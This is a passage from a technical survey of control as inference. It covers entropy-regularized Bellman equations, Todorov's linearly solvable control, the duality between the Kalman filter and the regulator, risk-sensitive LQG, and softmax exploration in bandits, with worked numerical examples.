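Other authors make similar corrections in different ways. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) reports that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues added an entropy correction that penalizes plans relying on lucky states. Rahme and Adams make the environment deterministic by treating a probability distribution over states as a single state. There are infinitely many such distributions, so they approximate Z with a geometric average over next states. The logarithm of a geometric average is an average of logarithms, so this approximation restores the expected value E[V(s′)], but it also makes the equation for Z nonlinear.

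*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the success variables and infers a probability distribution over whole policies, in which each policy's expected return determines its weight. Because the method averages over chance events before it weights the policies, a lucky outcome cannot dominate. The agent acts by sampling from this distribution.

### What the entropy bonus changes

Rawat points out that repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equations converges at the same rate as for the ordinary Bellman equation. The error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time, because log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. But it converges to the soft values, and the resulting policy is not optimal for the reward alone. The engine example, with its discount factor of 0.9, shows how large the difference can be:

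| Temperature λ | Soft value, good engine | Soft value, worn engine | Probability of replacing a worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.43 | 8.70 | 0.488 |
| 0.1 | 5.38 | 4.35 | 0.905 |
| Limit as λ → 0 | 5.34 | 4.31 | 1 |

At λ = 1 the owner keeps a worn engine slightly more often than they replace it, although replacing it is better. The owner's later decisions are random too, and 24% of the time they will replace an engine that is still good. A new engine is therefore worth less to this owner than to one who always decides well. The soft values are also much higher than the true ones, mostly because they include entropy bonuses for all future decisions.

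The policy also gives every action a nonzero probability, however bad the action is. Rawat considers this a drawback when some actions would be catastrophic.

An existing algorithm needs only a small change to use this objective. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters to make actions more probable when they lead to high returns. Levine shows that subtracting λ log π(a|s) from the reward at each step makes such a method maximize reward plus entropy. The log-probability of the agent's action becomes part of its reward, and less probable actions earn a larger bonus.

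### Problems where the agent can buy better odds

For some control problems, the log of the expected exponential is the correct backup. Emanuel Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), introduced a class in which the controller does not pick from a list of actions. Instead, it directly chooses the probabilities u(x′|x) of moving from state x to each next state x′. Left alone, the system would follow its passive dynamics, p(x′|x). The cost of each step is

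q(x) + KL(u‖p),

where q(x) is the cost of being in the state and the KL divergence is the cost of control. Todorov sets the temperature to 1. As *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains, without the control cost the controller would simply move to the lowest-cost state with certainty. The controller also cannot make an impossible transition possible. Otherwise Todorov (2009) allows any state costs and any passive dynamics.

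Todorov interprets the control cost as a payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. Some prices are negative, so the controller receives money if the system moves to a state the controller was steering away from. The expected payment equals the KL divergence.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onward, which is a value with its sign reversed. The controller has to minimize KL(u‖p) + E_u[v(x′)]. This is again a choice with a reference distribution, so the best transition probabilities are proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)). Substituting them into the Bellman equation and writing z(x) = exp(−v(x)) gives

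z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The equation is linear in z and requires no search over actions. It is also the recursion for the probability of success, with exp(−q(x)) as the probability of success at one step. For a controller that can change the odds of the coin toss, 2.31 is the right score. The controller incurs a penalty of 0.676 for changing the odds so that it wins 99.8% of the time.

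A small example has three squares in a row, with a goal at the left end. From the middle square, the passive dynamics move left or right with equal probability, and from the right end they always return to the middle. Each step from either non-goal square costs 1. The linear equation gives z = 0.197 in the middle and 0.073 at the right end, so the expected costs are 1.62 and 2.62. The best controller moves left from the middle 93% of the time.

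If each step costs 50 instead, the expected costs divided by 50 are 1.014 and 2.014, close to the true distances of 1 and 2. The control cost stays bounded as the step cost grows, so these ratios converge to the true distances. Todorov used this method to find shortest paths through a larger grid, and with a step cost of 50 the rounded results matched the true distances.

Todorov also approximated ordinary decision problems by finding a linearly solvable problem that matched the costs and transition probabilities of every available action. In a grid world with obstacles and random costs, the optimal values of the two problems were closely correlated (R² = 0.986). The values in the approximation were lower because its controller had more options.

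Z-learning estimates z from observed transitions when the passive dynamics are unknown. After a move from state i to state j, it shifts the estimate of z(i) toward exp(−q(i)) z(j). Todorov compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each state and action. They were equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. The setup favored Z-learning, because Todorov built the problems from linearly solvable ones and both methods learned from random behavior. Discounting raises each z(x′) in the equation to the power γ, which makes the equation nonlinear.

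Neuroscientists have used the same mathematics to model planning in the brain. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021), a simulated planner had to find the path with the lowest total penalty through a seven-level decision tree with random penalties. Its average total was close to the lowest possible, although its default policy was uniform and had no information about the task.

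### The match with hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, we cannot see the state of a process, but each state produces a measurement with a known probability. An example is a ship whose position we know only from noisy radar readings. Let ρ(x,t) be the probability of all measurements from time t onward if the state at time t is x. It satisfies

ρ(x,t) = p(yₜ|x) Σ p(x′|x) ρ(x′,t+1),

where yₜ is the measurement at time t. Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), observed that this is the equation for z if p(yₜ|x) = exp(−q(x)). A state with a high cost corresponds to a state that makes the measurement unlikely.

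Smoothing, which estimates a past state from the whole record of measurements, multiplies ρ(x,t) by the probability of x given the earlier measurements and normalizes the result. The optimally controlled system also behaves exactly like the uncontrolled process given its future measurements, because both have transition probabilities proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′).

Todorov gives a separate result for deterministic control, based on the single most probable sequence of states. The total cost of this sequence is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the measurements and the movements. These costs are quadratic when the noise is Gaussian.

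In principle, programs for estimation can solve control problems, and vice versa. Todorov's example is the particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a set of samples. Most particle filters run forward in time, but control needs one that runs backward.

The match between control and estimation in Todorov's paper covers general estimation problems, but only control problems that meet strict conditions. In the continuous-time version, control must act in the same directions as the noise, and it must be penalized less where the noise is stronger. The paper's abstract states that only a subclass of control problems have estimation counterparts. In the discussion section, it is only a conjecture that problems outside this class may have none.

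This class of problems assumes that the controller can choose the transition probabilities freely. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) shows that such a controller would be noncausal, meaning that it responds to noise before the noise occurs, and reformulates the problem to avoid the assumption.

The engine problem is outside Todorov's class because the owner can only keep the engine or replace it, and cannot make a good engine less likely to wear out. The soft Bellman equations still apply, but the owner's soft value is only a lower bound on λ times the log-probability of success.

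## Quadratic costs as Gaussian log-probabilities: linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, costs and log-probabilities still agree when there are random disturbances. The states and actions are vectors of real numbers, the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian.

### The regulator

The regulator is the controller for the case where the state is visible. The state x and the action u change together according to

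x′ = Ax + Bu + w,

where A and B are matrices and w is noise with mean zero and covariance W. Each step costs ½(xᵀQx + uᵀRu), where the superscript T marks a transpose. The matrices Q and R hold the weights of the state cost and the action cost. (Q written without arguments is a cost weight here, unrelated to the Q-value.)

Suppose x is a ship's distance from its intended course and u is a correction, with x′ = x + u and a cost of ½(2x² + u²). There is no noise for now. If the cost from the next state onward is ½P′x′², the helmsman should choose u to minimize ½u² + ½P′(x + u)². The minimum is at u = −P′x/(1 + P′), and it equals ½x²P′/(1 + P′). Adding the state cost gives another quadratic, ½Px², with

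P = 2 + P′/(1 + P′).

This is the Riccati equation for the example, where P is the second derivative, or curvature, of the future cost. P is zero after the last step, and at successively earlier steps it is 2, 2.667, 2.727 and 2.732, converging to 1 + √3. At this limit, the best correction is −0.732x, so the gain is 0.732, and a ship that starts one unit off course is 0.268 units off at the next step. Its total cost is P/2, or 1.366.

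For matrices, the same minimization gives

P = Q + AᵀP′A − AᵀP′B(R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹BᵀP′A,

and the best action is −Kx with K = (R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹BᵀP′A.

Adding noise with variance W to the ship's movement raises the expected future cost by ½P′W at every step. This extra cost does not depend on u, so the gain is still 0.732. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the controller can act as if the noise were absent.

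This works only if the noise is additive. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) treats multiplicative noise, whose size depends on the state and the action, so the best gain depends on the noise. For example, if each correction has a random error with a standard deviation of half the correction's size, the ship's best gain falls to 0.637, because larger corrections bring larger errors.

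### The filter

Often the controller has only noisy measurements of the state, y = Hx + v, where v has covariance S. The Kalman filter keeps a Gaussian estimate of the state. It first predicts the next state, which increases the variance by the process noise, and then corrects the prediction toward the new measurement, which reduces the variance.

Suppose a different ship drifts randomly with variance 2 per step, and its radar has an error variance of 1. If the predicted variance is Σ, the filter moves its estimate a fraction Σ/(Σ + 1) of the way to the reading. The variance after this correction is also Σ/(Σ + 1), and the drift adds 2 before the next reading. The predicted variance therefore follows the same recursion as the regulator's P and settles at 2.732, where the filter moves its estimate 0.732 of the way to each reading.

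An LQG controller applies the regulator's gain to the filter's state estimate. Engineers can design the regulator and filter separately, since the gain does not depend on the noise and the filter does not depend on the costs.

### A quadratic cost is a Gaussian log-density

A Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s has the log-density −x²/(2s) − ½log(2πs). Setting s = λ/Q and multiplying by −λ gives

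−λ log p(x) = ½Qx² + ½λ log(2πλ/Q).

So a quadratic cost is λ times a negative Gaussian log-density, up to a constant, and the cost weight is λ divided by the variance. With λ = 1, the ship's state cost corresponds to a variance of 0.5 and its action cost to a variance of 1. A larger weight gives a narrower distribution. For a cost matrix Q, the covariance is λQ⁻¹. If some direction has no cost, the distribution is flat in that direction and cannot be normalized.

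*Variational Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Lambert, Bach and Bonnabel, 2024) applies this conversion to both the cost of a step and the future cost. In the linear case, exp(−future cost/λ) is proportional to a Gaussian density with covariance λP⁻¹. For the ship, the variance is 0.366λ.

### Kalman's duality

Rudolf Kalman described the match between the regulator and the filter in 1960, in the paper that introduced the filter. Kalman and Bucy (1961) called it the Duality Principle. The table gives the match with the values for the two ships:

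| Regulator | Kalman filter | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the future cost, P | Covariance of the prediction error, Σ | 2.732 |
| Dynamics, A | Transposed dynamics, Aᵀ | 1 |
| Effect of the action, B | Transposed measurement matrix, Hᵀ | 1 |
| Action cost, R | Measurement noise, S | 1 |
| State cost, Q | Process noise, W | 2 |
| Time remaining | Time elapsed | |

The reason for the match is visible in a single measurement. Suppose the ship's position x has mean 0 and variance 2.732, and we estimate it by −uy, where y = x + v is the reading and u is a number we choose. The error is (1 + u)x + uv, so its variance is

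2.732(1 + u)² + u².

This is twice the cost that the regulator minimizes when its ship is one unit off course. The best u is −0.732 in both problems, and the weight on the reading corresponds to the helmsman's correction. With a series of readings, the weights become a series of controls for a system that runs backward in time. *A Unified Control Theory Derivation of Discrete-Time Linear Ensemble Kalman Filters* (2026) derives the filter this way.

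### Todorov's objection and his replacement

Todorov argued in 2008 that Kalman's duality is an artifact of the LQG setting. One problem is that the duality transposes the matrix A, so if a nonlinear function a(x) replaces Ax in the regulator, there is no obvious function to replace Aᵀx in the filter.

The other problem is that the first row of the table matches a curvature with a covariance. If costs are negative log-probabilities, the curvature should match the inverse of a covariance. A future cost of ½ × 2.732x² corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 0.366, but Kalman's filter has a variance of 2.732. The row for the state cost has the same problem, since it pairs a large cost with a large noise variance.

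Todorov therefore replaced the Kalman filter with the information filter, which makes the same estimates but keeps track of the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹. In continuous time, its Riccati equation matches the regulator's as follows:

| Regulator | Information filter |
|---|---|
| Curvature of the future cost, P | Inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹ |
| Dynamics, A | Reversed dynamics, −A |
| Ease of control, BR⁻¹Bᵀ | Process noise, W |
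| State cost, Q | Information per measurement, HᵀS⁻¹H |
| Time remaining | Time elapsed |

The action now corresponds to the process noise and the state cost to the measurement. The minus sign in front of A reverses time, which cancels the reversal in the last row, so the two problems can run in the same direction in time.

Todorov's first theorem states the result in terms of probabilities. Take a control problem and an estimation problem with the same A and the same process noise, and suppose that

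BR⁻¹Bᵀ = W and Q = HᵀS⁻¹H,

and that every measurement happens to be zero. Then the probability of the present and future measurements, given the state x, is proportional to exp(−v(x)), where v(x) is the lowest expected future cost. The first condition says that noise is strongest in the directions where control is cheapest. Under the second, a state is costly to the extent that it makes a reading of zero unlikely.

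For the regulator's ship, the conditions require a process variance of 1 and a measurement variance of 0.5. The example has discrete steps, but the match still works. Just after a measurement, the filter's variance settles at 0.366. The next prediction raises it to 1.366, and the next measurement brings it back to 0.366, which is 1/2.732. (A forward filter gives the same number as the backward calculation in the theorem because A = 1.)

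The numbers agree because, for Gaussians, averaging over a variable and choosing its best value give the same quadratic up to a constant. The regulator minimizes ½u² + ½P′(x + u)² over the correction u, which leaves a curvature of 1/(1 + 1/P′). The estimator averages over the unknown noise, which turns a Gaussian with variance 1/P′ into one with variance 1 + 1/P′, whose inverse is the same number. With most other functions, averaging and choosing the best value give different shapes, which is why the soft and hard maximum differ by more than a constant in the engine example.

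In discrete time, a nonzero reading y acts as a target by changing the ship's state cost to (x − y)². Estimating the ship's past course from a radar record is therefore the same calculation as following a moving reference at the lowest cost. *Least-Squares State Estimation, LQR and LQ-Tracking* (2026) identifies the "control input" in this estimation problem as the best estimate of the disturbance.

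### Kalman's duality beyond the linear case

Todorov supported his objection by arguing that Kalman's duality had attracted attention for half a century, so someone would have found a straightforward generalization if one existed. Kim, Mehta and Meyn later found a generalization in *What is the Lagrangian for Nonlinear Filtering?* (2019), but it is not simple. Their dual problem requires a backward stochastic differential equation, which has a fixed end condition and whose solution at each time may depend only on the measurements made so far. Kim and Mehta develop this duality further in *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (2022) and recover Kalman's version as the linear-Gaussian case. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses a duality of this kind to study whether a nonlinear filter eventually forgets a wrong initial estimate.

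So the claim that Kalman's duality cannot extend beyond the LQG setting was too strong. But the objection about log-probabilities still holds, because the minimum cost in Kalman's version is an error variance, not a log-probability. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) solves a problem with one measurement using both Kalman's version and the log-probability version. With a prior variance of 2.732, a measurement variance of 1 and a reading y, both give the estimate 0.732y. The minimum cost is 0.732 for every reading in Kalman's version, whereas in the log-probability version it is 0.268y², which equals −2 log p(y) up to a constant and is therefore larger when the reading is more surprising.

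### Todorov's nonlinear theorem

In Todorov's second theorem, the action still has a linear effect and a quadratic cost, but the drift a(x) can be any function, and the state cost q(x) can be any function of the form ½‖h(x)‖². The sensor measures h(x) with unit noise. The matrices B, R and W may also depend on the state. If BR⁻¹Bᵀ = W everywhere and all measurements are zero, the probability of the future measurements is again proportional to exp(−v(x)).

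The proof is short in one dimension. In continuous time, after choosing the best action, the lowest future cost satisfies

−∂v/∂t = q + a v_x + ½W v_xx − ½(B²/R) v_x²,

where the subscripts mark derivatives with respect to x. The last term makes the equation nonlinear. Now write v = −log z. The second derivative v_xx produces an extra term z_x²/z², and its coefficient is ½W. The last term of the equation produces the same expression with coefficient −½B²/R. The two cancel if W = B²/R, leaving

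−∂z/∂t = −qz + a z_x + ½W z_xx.

This equation is linear in z, and the probability of the measurements also satisfies it. The equation is the continuous counterpart of the linear equation for discrete states in Todorov's linearly solvable problems.

The noise condition restricts which control problems qualify only in the nonlinear theorem, where the noise changes the shape of the future cost. For a linear regulator, the curvature P does not depend on the noise, so we can always choose an estimation problem with the right process noise. With a general temperature λ, dividing all costs by λ turns the condition into W = λBR⁻¹Bᵀ, so in a one-dimensional problem the noise and the action cost together determine λ.

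Wendell Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter had already used the logarithm in 1982 to transform the main equation of nonlinear filtering into a control equation, as *Duality for nonlinear filtering* recounts. Todorov acknowledged this work but considered it less natural because it used the forward filter, which summarizes past measurements, whereas a future cost corresponds to the probability of future measurements.

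### The regulator with an entropy bonus

The regulator so far is deterministic. If it also earns λ per nat of entropy in its actions, its best policy in each state is the softmax policy, with a density proportional to

exp(−[½uᵀRu + ½(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu)]/λ).

The exponent is quadratic in u. Completing the square turns the terms that contain u into −½(u + Kx)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u + Kx)/λ, where K is the ordinary gain. The policy is therefore Gaussian, with

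mean −Kx and covariance λ(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹.

The policy's covariance is the same in every state. The soft value comes from integrating the exponential over u, which for a Gaussian gives the ordinary minimum plus a constant. So the Riccati equation, P and K are unchanged. For the ship, the mean correction is −0.732x at every temperature λ, and the variance is λ/3.732 = 0.268λ.

*Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Zhu, Gao and Li, 2026) proves that no other admissible policy, Gaussian or not, does better in the discounted version, where γBᵀPB replaces BᵀPB. (The paper's covariance has an extra factor of ½ because its costs are written without the ½.) The proof requires only that the disturbances be independent, with mean zero and finite covariance. They need not be Gaussian, so the policy is Gaussian because the costs are quadratic and the dynamics are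 linear.

Their proof extends the identity for a single choice to a whole sequence. A policy's total cost, including the entropy term, exceeds the minimum by λ times the discounted sum of its expected KL divergences from the best policy. Suppose there is no discounting and the helmsman starts one unit off course. In the first step, the helmsman aims to cancel the whole error, with the same spread as the best policy, and then follows the best policy. The KL divergence is 0.134/λ at the first step and zero afterwards, so the mistake adds 0.134 to the total cost at any temperature λ.

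The ship's average correction stays optimal at high temperatures, unlike the engine owner's choices, which became systematically worse. The randomness adds λ/2 to the expected cost per step for each dimension of the action, whatever the matrices are. The entropy bonus is harder to interpret than in the engine example, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the units and can be negative. The entropy of the ship's correction is 0.761 nats at λ = 1 and −0.391 nats at λ = 0.1.

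The random policy also gives the distribution of the ship's next position in the estimation problem. In Todorov's matching problem for the ship, the process variance is 1 and the measurement variance is 0.5. If the ship is at 1 now and every later reading is zero, its next position has mean 0.268 and variance 0.268. Under the random policy with λ = 1 and no other noise, the ship's position after one step has the same distribution.

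Lambert and colleagues also add a bonus for the entropy of the environment's noise. In the linear problem, the noise has the same entropy whatever the controller does, so the bonus is constant and the solution is again the usual regulator. With nonlinear dynamics, the future cost is generally not quadratic and the exact policy is not Gaussian. In that case they fit the closest Gaussian, which leads to a Riccati equation containing averages over the states and actions being fitted.

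As with a single choice, doubling the costs and λ together leaves the policy unchanged.

### When the cost is inside an exponential

Certainty equivalence depends on averaging the cost itself. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied regulators whose criterion instead averages an exponential of the total cost G. One version minimizes −λ log E[exp(−G/λ)], the risk-seeking criterion that results from conditioning on success. The other minimizes λ log E[exp(G/λ)] and is risk-averse. The optimal controller is still linear in both versions, but its gain depends on the noise covariance.

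For the ship, averaging over noise with variance W changes the curvature P′ to 1/(1/P′ + W/λ) in the risk-seeking version and to 1/(1/P′ − W/λ) in the risk-averse one. The rest of the calculation is as before. With λ = 1, the long-run gains are:

| Criterion | W = 0 | W = 0.25 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | 0.732 | 0.612 | 0.414 |
| Expected cost | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Risk-averse | 0.732 | 0.915 | none |

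Jacobson showed that these controllers also solve deterministic games, which explain the numbers. In the risk-seeking version, a second player helps the controller by choosing the noise, with a larger penalty for less likely disturbances. With W = 1 and the ship one unit off course, the helmsman corrects by −0.414 and counts on a lucky disturbance of another −0.414. The two are equal because the action and the noise have the same quadratic penalty, ½u² and ½w². Real noise has mean zero, so it doesn't provide this help on average, and the helmsman's average cost per step is 1.653, compared with 1.366 for the ordinary regulator.

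In the risk-averse version, the second player is an opponent. With W = 0.25, the helmsman corrects by −0.915, and the opponent pushes the ship back out by 0.229. If W/λ is greater than 1/3, the penalty on the opponent's pushes is so small that the criterion is infinite under every controller in any sufficiently long problem.

Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, derive the opponent from the Gibbs variational principle. The opponent shifts the mean of the noise by g, and the penalty ½gᵀW⁻¹g is the KL divergence between the shifted and the original Gaussian. They also add random exploration to the actions, and the opponent can shift that noise too, with a similar penalty.

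Whittle, in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981), showed that modified forms of certainty equivalence and of the separation between estimation and control still hold under the exponential criterion. The modification matters when the state is hidden, because a risk-sensitive controller's estimate depends on how heavily the cost function penalizes different errors, while an ordinary Kalman filter depends only on the dynamics and the noise. James (1994) describes two limits of the general problem. As the sensitivity to risk goes to zero, with λ growing, the problem reduces to the ordinary regulator. As the noise goes to zero and λ shrinks in proportion, it becomes a game. In the ship example, the gain depends on the noise and the temperature only through the ratio W/λ, so shrinking both in proportion leaves it unchanged.

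## Softmax exploration over Q-values

In the control problems so far, the agent could calculate its Q-values. In reinforcement learning it usually has to estimate them from experience, which depends on the actions it chooses. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find out that another action is better. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, treats the current estimates as unnormalized log-probabilities and samples actions from the resulting distribution.

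### The algorithm and its temperature

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, set out the standard version, Boltzmann Q-learning. The agent starts with some estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. At each step it samples an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves the estimate for that one state and action a fraction β of the way toward

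r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

The Q-learning target uses the ordinary maximum, whereas the soft Bellman equations use the soft value. The softmax therefore affects only how the agent chooses actions while it learns, and the estimates approach the ordinary optimal Q-values.

Suppose the engine owner starts with all estimates at zero, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The first time the engine is good, the owner keeps or replaces it with equal probability. If the owner keeps it, the reward of 1 raises the estimate for keeping a good engine to 0.1. The next time the engine is good, the owner keeps it with probability 0.731.

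Computing the exponentials directly can fail at low temperatures. With Q = 2 and λ = 0.001, exp(Q/λ) = exp(2000), which is too large for a computer's standard number format. The code in *CoupVisor* (2026) therefore subtracts the largest Q/λ from every Q/λ before exponentiating, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

At very low temperatures the agent is greedy, taking the action with the highest estimate, and at very high temperatures it chooses uniformly. In ε-greedy exploration, a common alternative, the agent chooses uniformly with probability ε and greedily otherwise. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the second-best and worst actions each have probability 0.033, however bad the worst one is. With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, softmax exploration at temperature λ = 0.5 gives the second-best and worst actions probabilities of 0.117 and 0.016. But unlike ε, the temperature must be rescaled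 if the units of reward change.

The temperature usually starts high and falls as the estimates improve. Singh and colleagues use λ = 1/(b log(n + n₀)) at step n, where b and n₀ are positive constants. The temperature then falls very slowly. With b = 1 and a small n₀, it is 0.145 after a thousand steps and 0.072 after a million.

### The softmax as a noisy maximum

An agent can also sample from a softmax policy by adding random noise to each Q-value and choosing the action with the largest sum. The noise must come from a Gumbel distribution. In the standard version, the probability that a sample is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives its mean as about 0.577 and its variance as π²/6. To generate a sample, we draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log u).

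Let each action have the score Q(a) + λg(a), with an independent Gumbel variable g(a) for each. The proof in *SofT-GRPO* (2025) fixes the noise g of one action j and multiplies the probabilities that every other action scores lower. The product is the exponential of −e⁻ᵍ times the sum of exp((Q(i) − Q(j))/λ) over the other actions i. We then average over g, whose density is e⁻ᵍ exp(−e⁻ᵍ). If S is the same sum with action j included, the result is

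∫ e⁻ᵍ exp(−S e⁻ᵍ) dg = 1/S,

which is the softmax probability of action j.

The highest score also has a Gumbel distribution. If we subtract 0.577 from each noise variable so that its mean is zero, the expected highest score equals the soft value, as *A simple city equilibrium model with an application to teleworking* (2022) proves. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 with λ = 1, the soft value is 2.408. The winning action's Q-value averages 1.575, so its noise averages 0.832, which is the policy's entropy. The entropy bonus in the soft value is therefore the average noise added to the winning action's Q-value.

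The same holds for each action separately. *A\* Sampling* (2014) shows that the highest score is independent of which action has it. So when the action with Q = 0 wins, the expected highest score is still 2.408, and all of it comes from noise. In general, an action's average noise when it wins equals its negative log-probability.

Economists use the same mathematics to describe consumers. In the random-utility approach that Daniel McFadden developed, a person's utility for each option is a part the researcher can predict plus a part the researcher cannot see, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that the choice probabilities follow a softmax when the unseen parts are independent Gumbel variables. The consumer's choice looks random only because the researcher cannot see the whole utility, whereas a learning agent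 adds the noise on purpose.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) compares this derivation with an older one by Luce, who in 1959 required that the relative probability of two options not depend on what else is available. Yellott showed in 1977 that a random-utility model with independent errors meets this requirement only if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. The requirement also means that adding copies of one option makes the others less likely. Two equally good options each have probability 0.5, but if we add 98 copies of the first, the probability of the second falls to 0.01.

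### Why no simple cooling schedule works

The softmax rule uses only the value estimates, so an estimate based on one trial has the same effect as one based on a million. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) measures the resulting loss of reward in the simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit. A bandit has no states and K actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. The regret after T rounds is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Good algorithms have regret that grows only as log T, which Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 is the best possible rate.

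If two arms' average rewards differ by Δ, an agent using softmax with temperature λ picks the worse arm with probability about exp(−Δ/λ), even when it knows both averages exactly. For logarithmic regret, this probability has to fall about as fast as 1/t, where t is the round number, so the temperature must eventually be no higher than about Δ/log t.

Cooling this fast from the start can leave the agent choosing the worse arm forever when it has to estimate the averages. In the example of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the worse arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the better arm gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and otherwise 0. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the agent tries each arm once, then uses the temperature 1/(4 log t). With probability 0.4, the better arm's first trial gives 0, which makes the estimates 0 and 0.5. The probability of trying the better arm in round t is then 1/(1 + t²), which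 falls so quickly that the agent has a 68% chance of never trying that arm again. So in 27% of all runs, the agent loses 0.1 per round on average forever, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret can grow this way under any schedule that keeps the temperature below 1/(2 log t) from the start. For a gap of 0.1, a schedule that avoids this growth has temperatures about five times too high for logarithmic regret.

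They did find a schedule with logarithmic regret, which keeps the temperature at 1 for 16eK log T/Δ² rounds and then drops it to Δ/log(tΔ²). But it requires knowing T and Δ in advance, and an agent that knew Δ would already know a good deal about the problem. For two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first phase lasts about 120,000 rounds, in which the agent chooses almost at random. The regret bound also grows as 1/Δ², while the best algorithms achieve 1/Δ.

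Singh and colleagues found a similar difficulty in Markov decision processes. With their logarithmic schedule, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values, but the bound on regret after N steps has a term that grows as N to the power 1 − bΔ/2. Here Δ is now the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal action in any state, and b is a constant that must be small to ensure enough exploration. For the engine problem, with rewards shifted so that none is negative, the best exponent their theorem allows is about 0.999, so the bound is almost useless, though the actual regret may be lower. Adding a small, slowly shrinking probability of a uniformly random action lowers the exponent to just above 0.9, whatever the gap. Algorithms that favor uncertain actions achieve an exponent of 0.5.

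### Scaling the noise to the evidence

The ordinary softmax adds noise of the same size to every estimate and picks the largest result. To fix this, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give each arm noise of size C/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm and C is a constant. They call this Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration.

In the example above, suppose C is 0.5 and the better arm gave no reward on its only trial. Once the agent has tried the other arm many times, that arm's score stays very close to 0.5. The better arm's score is 0.5 times a Gumbel variable, so this score exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.31. This probability does not shrink over the rounds, so the agent soon tries the better arm again.

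The method does not need to know the number of rounds T or the gap Δ. With K arms, its regret is at most of order K log²T/Δ, and over all possible gaps it is at most of order √(KT) log K. A matching lower bound shows that the factor log K in the second bound cannot be removed for this method. UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the arm with the largest sum, has a better bound for a given gap, with log T instead of log²T. Its bound over all gaps is of order √(KT log T), which is worse when T is large compared with K.

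With noise of different sizes, however, the choice probabilities no longer have a simple formula, and differences in estimated value are no longer differences in log-probability. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, study a rule from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Maillard that keeps a formula. It gives each arm a probability proportional to

exp(−n d²/(2σ²)),

where d is how far the arm's estimate is below the highest one and σ measures the noise in the rewards. With σ = 0.5, the better arm in the example has a probability of 0.38 after its one failure. If the same shortfall of 0.5 had persisted over a hundred trials, its probability would be about e⁻⁵⁰. The log-probability here measures the evidence against an arm, and the size of the arm's shortfall is only part of that evidence.

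Bian and Jun prove that, for a fixed problem, this rule's regret grows as slowly as possible, even down to the constant factor, and that its worst-case regret is of order √(KT log T). They recommend it as a replacement for Boltzmann exploration. Analysts also need exact probabilities after the experiment to estimate from the recorded choices how a different policy would have done.

*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ordinary softmax but interrupts it with short phases in which the agent tries every arm equally often. The regret grows as K log¹⁺ᵃT for any chosen a > 0, but the constant terms are so large that the guarantee gives no information about any realistic number of rounds. With a gap of 0.1 and both of the method's parameters set to 1, one of these terms contains 2^4,436. The experiments are better evidence for the method, which matched or beat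 the best existing bandit algorithm with very little extra exploration when used to speed up the training of handwriting and speech classifiers.

### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) applies the criticism to control as inference, which also produces softmax policies. Its first example is a one-step problem with N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N each give slightly less (0.999 in the paper's experiment). Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time. The agent considers these equally likely and can find out which is true by trying action 2 once.

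If the agent will face the choice many times, it should try action 2 at once. At worst, it loses 3 units of reward once, and at best it gains 1 unit in every later round. This strategy has an expected regret of 1.5, compared with 2 for Thompson sampling, which picks one possible world at random according to the agent's beliefs and does what would be best in that world.

A softmax policy over expected rewards uses only each action's mean, which is 0 for action 2 and about 1 for the others. With 100 actions and temperature λ = 1, it chooses action 2 about once in 270 rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, it does so about once in 2.2 million rounds. Even uniform choice takes 100 rounds on average to try action 2, so no temperature works well when there are many actions.

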